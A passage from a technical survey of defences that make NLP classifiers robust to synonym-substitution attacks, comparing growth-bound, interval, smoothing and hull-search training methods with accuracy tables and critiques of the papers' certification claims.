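Another family of methods limits the network's sensitivity. A growth bound matrix M holds, for each output i and input coordinate j, a number M_ij that is at least as large as the absolute value of the derivative of output i with respect to input j, everywhere in the region considered. If the attacker moves input j by at most |δ_j|, output i changes by at most

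Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

The region over which the derivatives are bounded makes a large difference. The earlier network with score ReLU(d1 + d2) − ReLU(d1) gives 0.8 for "good", and both other words lie 0.4 away in each coordinate. Inside the box around the three words, both ReLUs are on, so the derivatives are 0 for d1 and 1 for d2. The score can therefore fall only to 0.4, which certifies the text. Over all possible inputs, either ReLU might be off, and the derivative for d1 can be anything from −1 to 1. The guaranteed score is then 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which is just not enough to certify the text. Adding the absolute weights along each path gives a limit of 2 for d1 and a guaranteed score of −0.4, the same as with intervals.

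*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) derives such matrices for three kinds of network and adds the sum of their entries to the training loss. For a CNN, each entry is the largest absolute filter weight that can apply to that input coordinate. This holds for every possible input, so it is a valid bound on the convolution and pooling over the whole hull. But the bound doesn't depend on the particular text, and it adds up the effects of all replaced words. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response of each filter, which depends on one window of three to five words at a time, so the sum can be many times too large for a long review.

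For an LSTM, the matrix bounds how the output of a single step reacts to the current word and to the previous hidden and cell states, given intervals for all three. In the experiments, the training penalty applies only to the last step in each reading direction, so it leaves out how much a swap early in the review changes the incoming state. Covering the whole review would require multiplying the matrices of all the steps. Because their entries are never negative, effects of opposite sign could not cancel, and the bound would loosen with each step, as interval bounds do with depth.

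A third network in the paper, S4, updates its state by a linear rule, so the matrix for one step is exact. The classifier trained with it still kept only 49.4% accuracy under one attack, while the standard version had 88.1% accuracy on unmodified reviews. Controlling each step was evidently not enough to control the combined effect of hundreds of steps.

The comparison with interval training uses accuracy under attack. PWWS ranks words by their influence on the score and replaces them greedily. PSO searches many altered copies at once, as the genetic attack does. On film reviews, in percent:

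| Network | Training | Unmodified | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | intervals | 81.7 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| CNN | growth bounds | 90.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 84.3 |
| LSTM | intervals | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| LSTM | growth bounds | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |

Growth bounds give much higher accuracy than intervals on unmodified reviews, and a training pass for the LSTM takes 25 seconds instead of almost five minutes. Under attack, the CNNs are about equally accurate with either method, except against PSO, and the LSTM is 9 to 17 points more accurate with growth bounds. None of these accuracies is certified, although the paper calls the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy". Certifying them would require computing the bound for each test review and counting the reviews whose margin stays positive.

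Bouri and colleagues extended the method in 2026 by also bounding the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. Their guarantee adds a term to the previous one:

change in output i ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

where T_ijk limits the second derivative for inputs j and k. They present this as a tighter guarantee. But the first sum already bounds the change on its own, because M limits the derivative everywhere, and the added term is never negative. With the same M, the new bound can only be looser. It could become tighter if the first sum used the actual derivatives at the original text instead of their worst case, since the second sum would then be small for small changes. As it stands, T acts as an extra penalty in training.

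That penalty also restricts the choice of activation function. A ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Bouri and colleagues used tanh in their CNN.

The new classifiers' accuracy under attack counts only texts that they classified correctly before the attack. The figures for the other methods match those in the 2025 paper, which describes them as accuracy on randomly sampled texts, so the reported gains come largely from the change in counting. On film reviews, the new CNN classifies 79.4% of unmodified texts correctly and withstands PWWS on 80.3% of those, or about 64% of all reviews, compared with 75.9% for interval training. The same conversion gives about 76% for the new LSTM, level with the 2025 version and well above interval training.

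### The size of certified networks

The largest networks with a deterministic certificate against synonym sets appear to be Transformers with a few layers, trained from scratch on short texts. Xu and colleagues' model is typical, with one layer and 64 numbers per word. No deterministic method seems to have certified a classifier as large as the basic version of BERT for full synonym lists. BERT is a pre-trained Transformer from 2018, and its basic version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per word, which is small by 2026 standards.

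*Bridging Robustness and Generalization* lists 90.6% accuracy for its method with BERT under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with near neighbours. BERT, with its weights frozen, supplies the word vectors for a smaller classifier, but the growth bound covers only the smaller classifier. Replacing one word changes BERT's vectors for all the others, and the bound does not limit how much they change.

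Other methods certify BERT by randomised smoothing. They classify many randomly altered copies of the text, take a vote, and calculate from the vote how large a change could overturn it. The network can be any size because the method only needs its predictions. But the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty, and it applies to the voting procedure, which has to run the network many times per text.

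### Searching the hull instead of bounding it

The hull is also useful without bounds because it is continuous, so a training algorithm can move through it by following gradients, which is impossible in a list of separate words.

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) replace each word's vector with a random weighted average of its synonyms' vectors. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to 1. One setting controls whether a typical draw lands near a single word or near the average of them all. A few gradient steps then move each random point toward a nearby blend with higher classifier loss, and training uses all the points along the way. Training updates the vectors of all the blended words, so the synonyms move together.

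At test time, the trained classifier samples blends again and averages its predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. If an attacker has already replaced a word, the samples come from the synonyms of the replacement, not those of the original. The same asymmetry can void an interval certificate. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger hull that also includes the synonyms' synonyms, at less than half the weight. With eight synonyms per word, this hull can include up to 73 words per position. The procedure resembles randomised smoothing, but they derive no certificate from it.

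Dong and colleagues search directly for the worst blend. They store one unrestricted number per synonym and pass these numbers through a softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1, so the blend stays in the hull. They then take ten gradient steps to move the classifier's output on the blended text as far as possible from its output on the original. A penalty on the entropy of the weights, which is high when they are spread over many words, steers the search towards single words. Training a classifier on film reviews this way took about two hours on one graphics processor.

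They compared the result with Jia and colleagues' interval-trained networks under the genetic attack and PWWS. Figures are percentages of test texts classified correctly.

| Task and network | Intervals: unmodified | Genetic | PWWS | Hull search: unmodified | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| Film reviews, CNN | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |
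| SNLI, bag of words | 79.4 | 75.0 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| SNLI, attention | 77.1 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 72.8 |

Hull search has higher accuracy under attack in every row, by 14 to 18 points for the LSTM and by about 1 to 7 points in the other rows. On SNLI, though, its accuracy on unmodified pairs is slightly lower.

The entropy penalty accounts for much of the gain against PWWS. Without it, the film-review CNN's accuracy under that attack was only 61.6%, compared with 75.7% at a penalty weight of 10. Raising the weight to 15 increased accuracy under PWWS to 78.3% but reduced accuracy under the genetic attack from 78.2% to 76.1%. Dong and colleagues suggest that too strong a penalty keeps the search from finding damaging points. They chose 10 as a compromise between the two attacks, and a different value might work better against a third.

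### What the attack figures can settle

Only the interval-trained networks have both a lower and an upper limit on robust accuracy. For Jia and colleagues' film-review LSTM, these are 63.0% and 64.7%. The hull-trained LSTM has a robust accuracy of at most 79.0%, but no experiment has established how far below that it is.

For Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained classifiers, exhaustive search lowered accuracy under attack by two points on synonyms and 49 on typing errors, and film reviews have far more combinations to search than either. The LSTM's 14-point lead may well be real, since two quite different attacks agree on it, but a better attack could erase the CNN's 3-point lead under the genetic attack.

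Under PWWS, the interval-trained LSTM scores 59.6%, below its certified 63.0%, and the CNN scores 69.5%, below its certified 74.2%. These scores do not contradict the certificates, because Dong and colleagues applied the language-model filter to the genetic attack but not to PWWS, so PWWS could use replacements that the certificates never covered. The PWWS scores therefore cannot be compared with the certified figures, but they are a fair test of how a defence handles a wider word list, and the hull-trained networks do better on that test.

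Changing the attack, the word lists and the network together can reverse the results. Dong and colleagues report that their training raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, while accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. The 2025 growth-bound paper reports 19.4% for the same defence on BERT under TextFooler, and 28.0% for Zhou and colleagues' defence. The two papers' figures for Dong and colleagues' defence also differ by ten points on unmodified reviews, so the training settings must have differed.

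In 2023, Wang and colleagues certified 84.78% of film reviews by combining interval training with word vectors shaped to fit in boxes. This lower limit on robust accuracy is above the upper limits of 79.0% and 78.2% for hull search. If the substitution lists and test samples were comparable, the interval-trained network is more robust, and no future attack could change that.
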